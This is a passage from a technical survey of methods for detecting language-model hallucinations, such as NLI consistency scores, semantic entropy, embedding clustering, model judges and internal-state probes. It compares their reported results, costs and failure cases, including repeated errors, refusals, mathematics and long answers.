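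Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) tried both approaches in *From RAG to Reality*. In the first, DeBERTa-v3-large produced three NLI probabilities for each claim and its reference. The researchers also used SciBERT, a model trained on scientific text, to turn both texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measured their similarity. A gradient-boosting classifier then predicted a label from the probabilities and the similarity. In the second, they fine-tuned DeBERTa on the competition's examples and used its label directly.

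| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Classifier on NLI probabilities and embedding similarity | 0.34 |
| The same, with SciBERT fine-tuned for the task | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.58 |

The first two rows use the same NLI model, so the gain from 0.34 to 0.51 came from adapting the embeddings to the task. Fine-tuned DeBERTa finished fourth in the competition. The winners' paper, *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned the same version of DeBERTa and got 0.57. Combining it with two fine-tuned ModernBERT models by majority vote raised the score to 0.60.

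The scores lose information because they reduce what the encoder computes to three numbers. The encoder's last step multiplies a vector of 1,024 numbers by a fixed matrix to produce three logits. The vector can change in at least 1,021 independent directions without changing any logit, and softmax discards one more. Suppose one claim adds a detail that its reference lacks, another extends a finding about cows to goats, and both get the same three probabilities. A classifier that receives only the probabilities must give both claims the same label, even if the experts labelled them differently.

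Fine-tuning can change the last matrix so that it uses more of this information, and change the earlier layers so that the vector represents distinctions that ordinary NLI training left out. But it does not solve every case. One claim was that all water sources were likely to be contaminated with antibiotics, while the references covered only engineered aquatic environments. The experts labelled this a contradiction, but both the classifier and the fine-tuned DeBERTa predicted entailment.

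Fine-tuned models can also learn how the annotators applied the labels. Schopf and colleagues found very similar claims with different labels, especially where a claim contained information missing from the reference. Some annotators labelled such claims unverifiable, while others labelled them contradictions. These inconsistencies limit every method's score and may partly explain why even the winner reached only 0.60.

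The result does not transfer directly to HalluCounter. In SciHal, a claim and its references contain the information a model needs to choose the label. In reference-free detection, neither the question about Australia's capital nor one other sampled answer is enough to show whether "Sydney" is correct. A fine-tuned encoder could learn to recognise suspicious answers or memorise some facts, but to measure agreement it would have to combine its results over all the samples.

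### Consistency scores without a trained classifier

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compared NLI-based scores with many alternatives. They published the methods as a free software package, uqlm, which includes scores based on sampled answers, token probabilities and model judges, and weighted combinations of these.

Two of its scores use an NLI model. The first compares an original answer *y* with *m* further samples *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. If *c*(*a*, *b*) is the contradiction probability with *a* as premise and *b* as hypothesis, the score is

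1 − the average over all *j* of (*c*(*y*, *y*ⱼ) + *c*(*y*ⱼ, *y*))/2.

Averaging the two directions makes the score independent of which answer comes first. But a neutral pair counts almost the same as agreement, so the score has the same weakness with "why" questions as the contradiction-based measure of Lin and colleagues. The second score is semantic entropy, rescaled so that 1 means complete agreement and 0 means every answer has a different meaning.

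The six test sets cover arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and short factual questions, with 1,000 questions from each set and 15 extra samples per question. The NLI-based scores were usually the best of those that use only text. The other text-only scores included embedding similarity and exact matching, which counts how many samples repeat the original answer word for word. The ranking of the other methods varied a lot across test sets. Embedding similarity was among the best on the science questions of AI2-ARC but near the bottom on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

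In an early version of the study, the best text-only score for Gemini 1.0 Pro on Natural Questions helped to select more reliable answers. Gemini got 28% of all the questions right, but 63% of those with a confidence score above 0.6. Its low accuracy meant there were many varied errors to detect. Bouchard and Chauhan found that all the text-only methods did worse when the samples varied little.

More samples helped, but each one helped less than the last, partly for a statistical reason. If the comparisons were independent, the random error in their average would shrink with the square root of their number. Going from one comparison to five would remove 55% of the error, and going from five to 15 only another 19% of the original amount. More samples would not help with errors that recur across samples.

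The package can also combine scores in a weighted average, with weights chosen to give the best AUC or F1 on labelled answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* reports in its NeurIPS abstract that, across four language models and six datasets, this ensemble beat the best single score in 18 of 24 comparisons by AUC and 16 of 24 by F1. The ensemble resembles HalluCounter more than the single scores do, because it also learns from labelled answers.

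Training a classifier on several good scores does not guarantee an improvement. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression on the same scores, and it did worse than most of the scores did individually. This is odd, because logistic regression can reproduce the ranking of any one score by giving the others a weight of zero. It may have fitted the training questions too closely, or its settings may have been unsuitable.

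Detectors for long answers usually split a response into claims and check each one against the other sampled responses. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that scoring whether the samples entail each claim worked as well as more complex methods, or better. SelfCheckGPT's NLI version is similar, but it scores sentences instead of claims and measures contradiction instead of entailment.

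### Embeddings in place of NLI

Semantic entropy needs an NLI model only to group answers by meaning. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) group them by embeddings instead. They put the question in front of each answer, embed each combined text, and group those that lie close together. They try different numbers of groups, reject any grouping in which a group is too spread out, and look for the point where adding another group brings little improvement.

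Embedding ten answers takes ten runs, compared with 18 to 90 NLI passes for ordinary semantic entropy. The groups are also easier to inspect, since each has one of the sampled answers at its centre and a measurable spread.

Raveendran and colleagues tested four models with about seven billion parameters on five datasets. Their method had the best or joint-best AUC in 15 of the 20 combinations, but the differences were small. Averaging the published results gives these figures:

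| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding semantic entropy | 0.791 |
| Semantic entropy with NLI and token probabilities | 0.786 |
| Semantic entropy with NLI and answer counts | 0.786 |

The lead of 0.005 may come from tuning. Raveendran and colleagues chose two thresholds separately for each model and dataset, picking the values that gave the highest AUC on labelled answers. They did not tune ordinary semantic entropy in this way. The results therefore support replacing the NLI model to save computation, but they do not show that embeddings detect errors better.

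The method did worse than ordinary semantic entropy on arithmetic problems for three of the four models. When two answers to the same question differ only in a number, the embeddings may be so similar that the method groups the answers together.

The last two rows differ by less than 0.001, so token probabilities added practically nothing to NLI-based semantic entropy in these tests. This helps black-box detection, since a detector can count answers without access to token probabilities. The published embedding method still uses them. A version that counted answers instead would be easy to build, but Raveendran and colleagues did not test one.

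### Language models as judges

A language model can also detect hallucinations by judging an answer without a correct one for comparison. This requires no further samples, and the model may have learned the fact in question. In Bouchard and Chauhan's early tests, however, such judges did badly. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, the best judge of Gemini's answers had an AUC of 0.51, while semantic entropy reached 0.88.

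The set-up explains some of this gap. The judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, could choose only "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". If a judge calls nearly every answer correct, most pairs of a right and a wrong answer have tied scores and the AUC is close to 0.5. The instructions also told the judges not to answer the question again, which ruled out redoing the arithmetic.

A later version of the study used a scale from 0 to 100 and found that the more accurate a model was on a dataset, the better it tended to judge other models' answers to it. The models of late 2026 are far more accurate than those Bouchard and Chauhan used, so the early results probably understate how well models can judge answers now. In the 2023 SelfCheckGPT tests, the prompt version already beat the NLI version.

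In SciHal, where the judges had a source text, DeepSeek-R1 had a weighted F1 of 0.49 and GPT-4o had 0.43, compared with 0.57 for Schopf and colleagues' fine-tuned DeBERTa. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim into parts reduced its score to 0.44, because it often rejected a whole claim over one unsupported detail that the experts had overlooked.

This comparison was unfavourable to language models. The test set contained only claims on which an expert and the organisers' language model had first disagreed, so if other language models make similar mistakes, it contained many cases that they get wrong. The judges also worked only from written definitions of the labels, while the fine-tuned models had learned from more than a thousand examples of how the experts applied them.

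### Probes of internal states

A probe is a small model that uses a language model's internal numbers to predict whether its output is false. *Truth from uncertainty*, an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes probes called uncertainty quantification heads. They attach to a language model without changing what it writes and estimate the credibility of each part of a text. The article reports the best results so far on detecting false claims, including on new kinds of prompts and in languages absent from the training data.

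A probe can classify an answer without further samples, because it uses internal states that the model has computed anyway. But it needs access to those states, labelled examples, and usually new training for each language model. HalluCounter also needs labels, but its NLI scores have the same format whichever model generated the answers.

The results MBZUAI reported on new prompts are encouraging, but a probe can also succeed by recognising which questions a model tends to get wrong. Testing the probe on subjects that were not in its training data, as Seo and colleagues did with theirs, would show how much the results depend on recognising such questions.

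### Results on the 2026 benchmarks

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li, Fang and colleagues, is the better guide to detection without a source text, because the NLI method it tests, SelfCheckGPT, compares an answer only with other sampled responses. SelfCheckGPT's AUC on question answering was at most 0.74, and the best detectors with access to internal states usually did better.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six detectors on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Some of the benchmark's questions come with a context passage. Cherif describes NLI-based detection as comparing claims with a source or retrieved evidence, which is closer to HALT-RAG than to HalluCounter. Self-evaluation had the highest AUC, at 0.688, followed by self-consistency, which compares the claims in five samples by overlap, at 0.638. The other four methods, with or without NLI, scored no higher.

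Semantic entropy, a model judge and a method labelled RAV tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than false ones. One possible cause is the way the benchmark combines its three subject areas. Cherif reports that the hallucination rate was 37 times as high in one area as in another, and the AUCs for the best methods pool all the areas.

Suppose, for example, that two areas have the same number of answers, with hallucination rates of 2% and 74%. A detector ranks the answers perfectly within each area but scores every answer in the first area above every answer in the second, perhaps because answers in the first are longer and vary more in wording. In about 77% of all pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, the hallucination comes from the second area and the correct answer from the first. The detector misranks all of these pairs, so its pooled AUC is only 0.23.

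Unlike a fixed formula, a trained classifier can learn that a score works in reverse. But if the reversal comes from the mix of subjects, the classifier will learn a rule that fails when the mix changes. HalluScan has only 50 questions per area, so in an area with a 2% hallucination rate, its four models would give only four false answers in total.

Detector rankings also change with the model that writes the answers. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026) observe this of existing detectors in general. They propose an approach based on multiple testing, a branch of statistics that deals with combining several tests.

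### What each method needs

The table lists what each method needs after the language model has written its first answer. Here *k* is the total number of answers and *m* is the number of extra ones.

| Method | Labelled examples | Source text | Access to the language model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCounter | Yes | No | Text | *k* − 1 answers and *k*² NLI passes |
| Average contradiction (uqlm) | No | No | Text | *m* answers and 2*m* NLI passes |
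| Embedding semantic entropy | For tuning | No | Token probabilities | Ten answers and ten embeddings |
| HALT-RAG | Yes | Yes | Text | Two NLI passes per pair of windows |
| Fine-tuned NLI model | Yes | Yes | Text | One or more NLI passes per claim |
| Model judge | No | Optional | Text | One run of the judge |
| Probe | Yes | No | Internal states | One run of a small module |

Methods that don't train on labelled examples still need some to choose a threshold for flagging answers. A few hundred may be enough, whereas SciHal provided about 3,600 training examples for fine-tuning and HalluCounter used tens of thousands of questions.

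Generating extra answers usually takes the most computation. According to the documentation for *UQLM* (2025), methods based on sampling work with any language model but take longer and require more generation. With ten answers in total, uqlm's average contradiction score needs 18 NLI passes and HalluCounter needs 100, but both need nine extra runs of the language model. HALT-RAG needs no extra runs, and for a source of 1,000 tokens and a short answer, it makes eight NLI passes, two for each of four windows.

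A judge's cost depends on its size. A large judge may cost more to run on one answer than a small language model costs to generate ten, while a service built on a large model could use a smaller judge. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that scores based on token probabilities, where these are available, require no extra generation. These scores were among the best methods they tested on some datasets, so a developer with access to token probabilities should compare them with NLI before paying for extra samples.

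## Factual errors that the scores miss

Urlana and colleagues checked HalluCounter's verdicts by hand and sorted the mistakes by cause. The table gives each cause as a share of the 500 questions they checked in each test set.

| Cause of the mistake | *Jeopardy!*, Llama-3-70B | Kaggle, Llama-3-70B | *Jeopardy!*, human-labelled | Kaggle, human-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled answers wrong | 21.4% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 11.4% |
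| Most sampled answers wrong | 0% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Failure of a component, such as the NLI model | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Refusals | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Total | 23.4% | 14.2% | 16.6% | 19.6% |

The paper's name for the first category is "complete inconsistency", but its example is five identical answers. The clue was to complete the phrase "an oldie but", and the correct answer is "Goodie". All five samples were "Goldfinger.", and HalluCounter accepted them. The category may also include sets of different wrong answers, especially on Kaggle, where wrong answers to maths problems often vary.

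HalluCounter flagged 17% of all the *Jeopardy!* questions that Llama-3-70B answered. At that rate, it would have flagged about 85 of the 500 checked questions. It missed 107 hallucinations in the first category alone, so it would have missed more than it caught.

### Repeated errors

Five copies of "Goldfinger." entail each other, so their average entailment is high and their average contradiction is low. Five copies of "Goodie." would get practically the same scores. No classifier can reliably separate the two sets from answer–answer scores alone, however many examples it trains on. The question–answer scores could differ, but an NLI model would score the right word higher only if it had learned the phrase.

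In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the best performance a detector could achieve using only the agreement between answers. They trained a neural network on the entailment scores between all pairs of ten answers from one model. In each of their tests, the best existing formula had an AUC close to the network's, so a more complex analysis of the same scores would probably add little.

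Tan and colleagues tested several kinds of detector on repeated errors and on errors that varied between samples. The table shows their AUCs, averaged over four language models and two datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
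| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same probe, combined with a probe of a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Every method did worse on repeated errors, and semantic entropy declined by far the most. Its AUC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary between samples, while repeated errors by definition do not. If all the repeated errors and a share *s* of the correct answers have an entropy of 0, the AUC is *s*/2. With *s* = 0.9, for example, it is 0.45.

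An error that appears in 14 of the 15 extra samples counts as varying, although its entropy is also low. The two columns therefore make the change look more abrupt than it is.

### Whether stronger models repeat more of their errors

Tan and colleagues counted varying and repeated errors for five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their errors.

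Models of different sizes also differ in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by comparing each Qwen3 model with itself, since Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before answering or answer directly, using the same weights. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. If the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5.

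Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they failed on different problems with and without reasoning. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes produced at least two wrong answers.

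With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%, but the errors that remained were more alike. A user might therefore receive fewer false answers even while the AUC of a consistency-based detector fell.

Agreement can also rise without a gain in accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to GPQA Diamond questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of the sets and was wrong in 36% of those, although the two models were about equally accurate overall.

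Part of this agreement comes from the multiple-choice format. Models tend to favour or avoid certain positions in the list of options, and shuffling the options reduced GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% on 48 questions. Some GPQA questions may also list a wrong answer as correct. Open questions like HalluCounter's have no list of options, so the 48% figure does not apply to them directly.

Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of three Claude models. Opus 4.7, the largest, gave the most consistent answers, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. These studies suggest that repeated errors make up a larger share of a stronger model's errors. They don't show that stronger models give more false answers in total.

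### Checking with a second model

If one model answers "Goldfinger" every time and another answers "goodie", the conflict shows that at least one of them is wrong. Xue and colleagues sampled ten answers from each of two models and measured the average NLI entailment between the two sets. If the second model always gave the correct answer, this average would estimate the chance that the first model was right. A weaker second model makes the estimate less accurate, but it can still correctly answer some questions that the first model gets wrong.

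The experiments covered 20 pairs of models on three question-answering datasets. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, combining agreement within a model with agreement between models raised the AUC by up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions, averaged over the models it checked. These figures cover all errors, so the gain on repeated errors alone could differ.

Checking a model of 7 billion parameters with a second model of 70 billion adds about ten times the original computation. Xue and colleagues therefore built a version that calls the second model only when the first model's answers show a moderate level of agreement. This version kept 95% of the gain with 13.5% to 28% fewer calls to the second model.

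However, the version that calls the second model less often accepts highly consistent answers without a second check, so it would accept "Goldfinger". To catch repeated errors, a detector would have to send unanimous answers to the second model too. A strong model's sampled answers all agree on most questions, so these extra checks would remove much of the saving in calls.

Tan and colleagues' combined probe needs to run the second model only once, on the question and the first model's answer. On Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors in SciQ, the original probe had an AUC of 0.83. A probe of Llama-3.1-70B alone reached 0.87, and combining the two added less than 0.01. A probe of the second model alone could therefore check answers from a commercial service that does not share its model's internal states, as long as the second model is open.

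### When two models share an error

A second model helps only if it does not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

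These figures aren't directly comparable because the 9.6% includes all the questions that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently, whereas the 87% covers only models that were wrong. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong answers, and the question writers may have made one especially tempting. The 9.6% is the better guide for open questions, but it comes from a single pair of models.

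Models from different companies also make the same errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, using the questions that both models in each pair got wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 questions, as Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and as Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Given how often each model chose each letter, they would have matched on about a third of the questions by chance. With only 12 questions, the difference for Opus could be due to chance.

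*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models agree more often on wrong answers if they come from the same company or are both accurate. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same option 97% of the time. A developer should therefore choose a second model from another family. Even then, the best available models may share more errors than weaker ones.

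Adding many more models is not a reliable solution. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several other models shared.

### Rephrasing the question

A developer can also rephrase the question for the same model. A model that reads "an oldie but this" as a request for the title of an old record might answer correctly if asked to complete the phrase. *SAC3* (2023) combines rephrased questions with a second model. It reports that comparing answers to equivalent questions can reduce repeated errors, possibly because a new wording removes an ambiguity.

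*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that an equivalent wording can correct from those that recur whatever the wording. With the first kind, the model can produce the right answer without new information, so rephrasing can reveal a conflict between answers, but with the second kind the answers still agree after rephrasing.

Which of the two is more common depends on the questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, persisted across prompts, while errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, looked more like random guessing. Rephrasing should therefore help least with widespread myths, which a second model may also have learned from similar text.

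Each new wording also requires new answers. Tan and colleagues estimate that methods that sample from both the original model and a second one need 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

### Questions with several right answers

Correct answers can vary too, as when a model is asked to name a river in France. Suppose it names the Loire four times, the Rhône three times and the Seine three times. With ideal NLI scores, each Loire answer has an average entailment of 3/9 with the other responses, and each Rhône or Seine answer has 2/9. Three guessed birthdays in the same proportions would get the same entailment scores.

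The contradiction scores could separate the two cases. Answers that name different French rivers do not conflict, because France has many rivers, but answers that give different birthdays for the same person do, because a person has only one. The NLI model can make this distinction only if it is given the question, which HalluCounter appears to leave out.

The training labels can make the problem worse. If the dataset lists only the Loire, both labelling methods will probably mark the other rivers as hallucinated, and the classifier will learn to treat acceptable alternative answers as errors. Urlana and colleagues acknowledge that some *Jeopardy!* clues may have several correct answers and that HalluCounter may struggle with them, but they do not measure how often this happens. Adding a second model would not solve the problem either, since it might name the Garonne.

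### Correct answers that differ in detail

The two-way entailment test in semantic entropy can separate answers that any reader would consider the same. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three examples in which a DeBERTa NLI model did not find entailment both ways:

- Two answers say that mitochondria supply cells with energy, but one adds "in the body".
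- Two answers say that heated ice melts and then boils, but they describe the steps in a different order.
- Two answers say that mammals are warm-blooded and have hair, but one mentions humans and dogs as examples.

Grewal and colleagues replaced NLI with the average similarity of the answers' embeddings. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, with five answers per question. For each method, they chose the threshold that best separated correct from wrong answers.

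| Model that answered | Correct answers flagged, semantic entropy | Correct answers flagged, embeddings | Wrong answers accepted, semantic entropy | Wrong answers accepted, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 22% | 17% | 26% |
| Phi-3.5 | 33% | 24% | 17% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 26% | 23% | 33% |

Embeddings produced fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Changing any detector's threshold can produce the same trade-off, so the first two columns alone do not prove that two-way entailment caused the false alarms. Balanced accuracy rose by only 0.01 to 0.04. The labels came from ROUGE-L, which tends to mislabel long correct answers.

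HalluCounter averages the scores instead of applying this test, but neutral scores can still give a detailed correct answer much the same averages as an answer with an invented detail.

### Invented additions

Suppose one answer says that Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw, and another adds the invented detail that she kept a tortoise. The first answer neither supports nor contradicts that detail, so the correct NLI label is neutral. The label would also be neutral if the second answer instead added that she had two daughters, which is true. A detector that checks only for contradiction will miss the invented detail.

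Research on summaries indicates how common such additions are. Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya, in *NLI to the Rescue*, match each NLI label to a way in which a summary can relate to its source document:

| NLI label | Type of summary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Intrinsic hallucination | The summary conflicts with the document |
| Neutral | Extrinsic hallucination | The document does not confirm or rule out the summary |
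| Entailment | No hallucination | The document supports the summary |

"Hallucination" here means a claim the source does not support. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones add information to it and may be true. In one collection of news summaries, 44.6% of the examples were extrinsic hallucinations and 14.4% were intrinsic, before more intrinsic ones were created by swapping names. About three quarters of the hallucinated summaries were thus extrinsic.

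An NLI model with no training on hallucinations classified examples into the three types with an F1 of 0.75, and further training raised this to 0.81. These scores may overstate how well the method works, because about two thirds of the intrinsic examples in the final dataset came from the name swaps, which are simpler than many real errors. The trained model also confused the two types of hallucination when a summary contained both.

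The mapping works less well for sampled answers. A document contains most of what a good summary should say, so an unsupported addition is suspicious, but another short answer may omit a detail that is true. If the model invents a detail, other samples that mention the subject may contradict it, but if none mention the subject, every comparison will be neutral. This problem is probably rare in HalluCounter's tests because most answers there are too short to include extra details, which may help explain why the neutral scores contributed so little.

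### Refusals

Ten replies that say "I don't know" all agree perfectly, so their answer–answer scores resemble those of a confident correct answer. Refusals worded differently can have the opposite effect. One model's replies to a wordplay clue whose answer is "succinct" included "Okay.", "Alright." and a complaint about insufficient context. An NLI model may label many pairs of such replies neutral, as it might with a set of guesses. HalluCounter flagged these replies as hallucinated, and Urlana and colleagues counted this as a mistake, as they did with the refusals to name *The Fugitive*.

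A developer can remove refusals before calculating the scores, because recognising "I don't know" takes no knowledge of the subject. Vague answers are harder to classify. Tan and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, then discarded the last group. Under their instructions, if the right number is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. Making that distinction requires the correct answer, which a detector does not have when deployed.

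### Mathematics

HalluCounter's tree ensemble performed close to chance on several sets of MathQA answers. The table lists the AUCs that Urlana and colleagues report for the best version of each classifier.

| Model that answered | Trees, string-matching labels | Trees, judge labels | BERT, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
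| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Mixture | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BERT did much better than the trees on most sets. For every model except Gemma, the best BERT version listed in the paper also reads the question and answer, so BERT's advantage may not come from the NLI scores.

Methods that compare samples can work well on maths. Semantic entropy reached an AUC of 0.88 on the arithmetic problems that Bouchard and Chauhan used. Wrong answers to hard problems can also vary widely. Althoubi found that two wrong answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, matched only 10% to 14% of the time when the models did not reason first. HalluCounter's poor results may be due more to its 32-token limit and the rarity of correct answers than to the subject.

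An NLI model is also an indirect way to compare numbers. It may label "x = 42" and "The answer is 41" as neutral, or fail to recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. A program can extract the final answers, convert them to a standard form and check whether they match, as Althoubi did. This takes almost no compute, but it cannot detect a wrong number that the answering model repeats across samples.

### Long answers

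An NLI model can miss a contradicted detail when the rest of the text matches, even though one such detail is enough in principle to make the whole answer a contradiction. Badathala and colleagues describe a summary that names two competitors correctly but replaces Corrine Hammond with Jamie Hughes. Their model did not flag the error, and they attribute mistakes of this kind to the large overlap between the summary and the document.

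Correct long answers also rarely entail each other, because each one includes different details. Suppose each of an answer's ten true claims has an independent 80% chance of appearing in another sample. The chance that all ten appear is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Most comparisons between correct answers would then be neutral, much like comparisons between answers with invented additions. Xue and colleagues kept to short question answering partly because it is often unclear whether two long passages agree.

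Averaging sentence scores can also hide an error. If one sentence in a ten-sentence passage has a contradiction score of 0.90 and the other nine each have 0.05, the passage scores only 0.135. A passage in which every sentence scored 0.15 would get a higher score, although none of its sentences has a high score.

Detectors for long answers usually split the answer into claims and score each one separately. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876" becomes one claim about the place and another about the year. If the other samples give 1867, only the claim about the year gets a high contradiction score, so the detector can show the user which part to doubt.

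Splitting answers into claims takes more computation. Checking a whole answer against nine other samples in one direction requires nine NLI passes, but checking ten claims from that answer separately requires 90. For all ten answers, the total rises from 90 passes to 900. A language model usually has to extract the claims, and it may omit one or change its meaning. Checking sentences, as SelfCheckGPT does, avoids the extraction step, but a sentence can still mix true and false claims.

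More claims also create more chances for a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 true claims has a 64% chance of getting at least one flag. A rule that rejects any answer with a flagged claim would reject most correct answers of this length. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more false claims.
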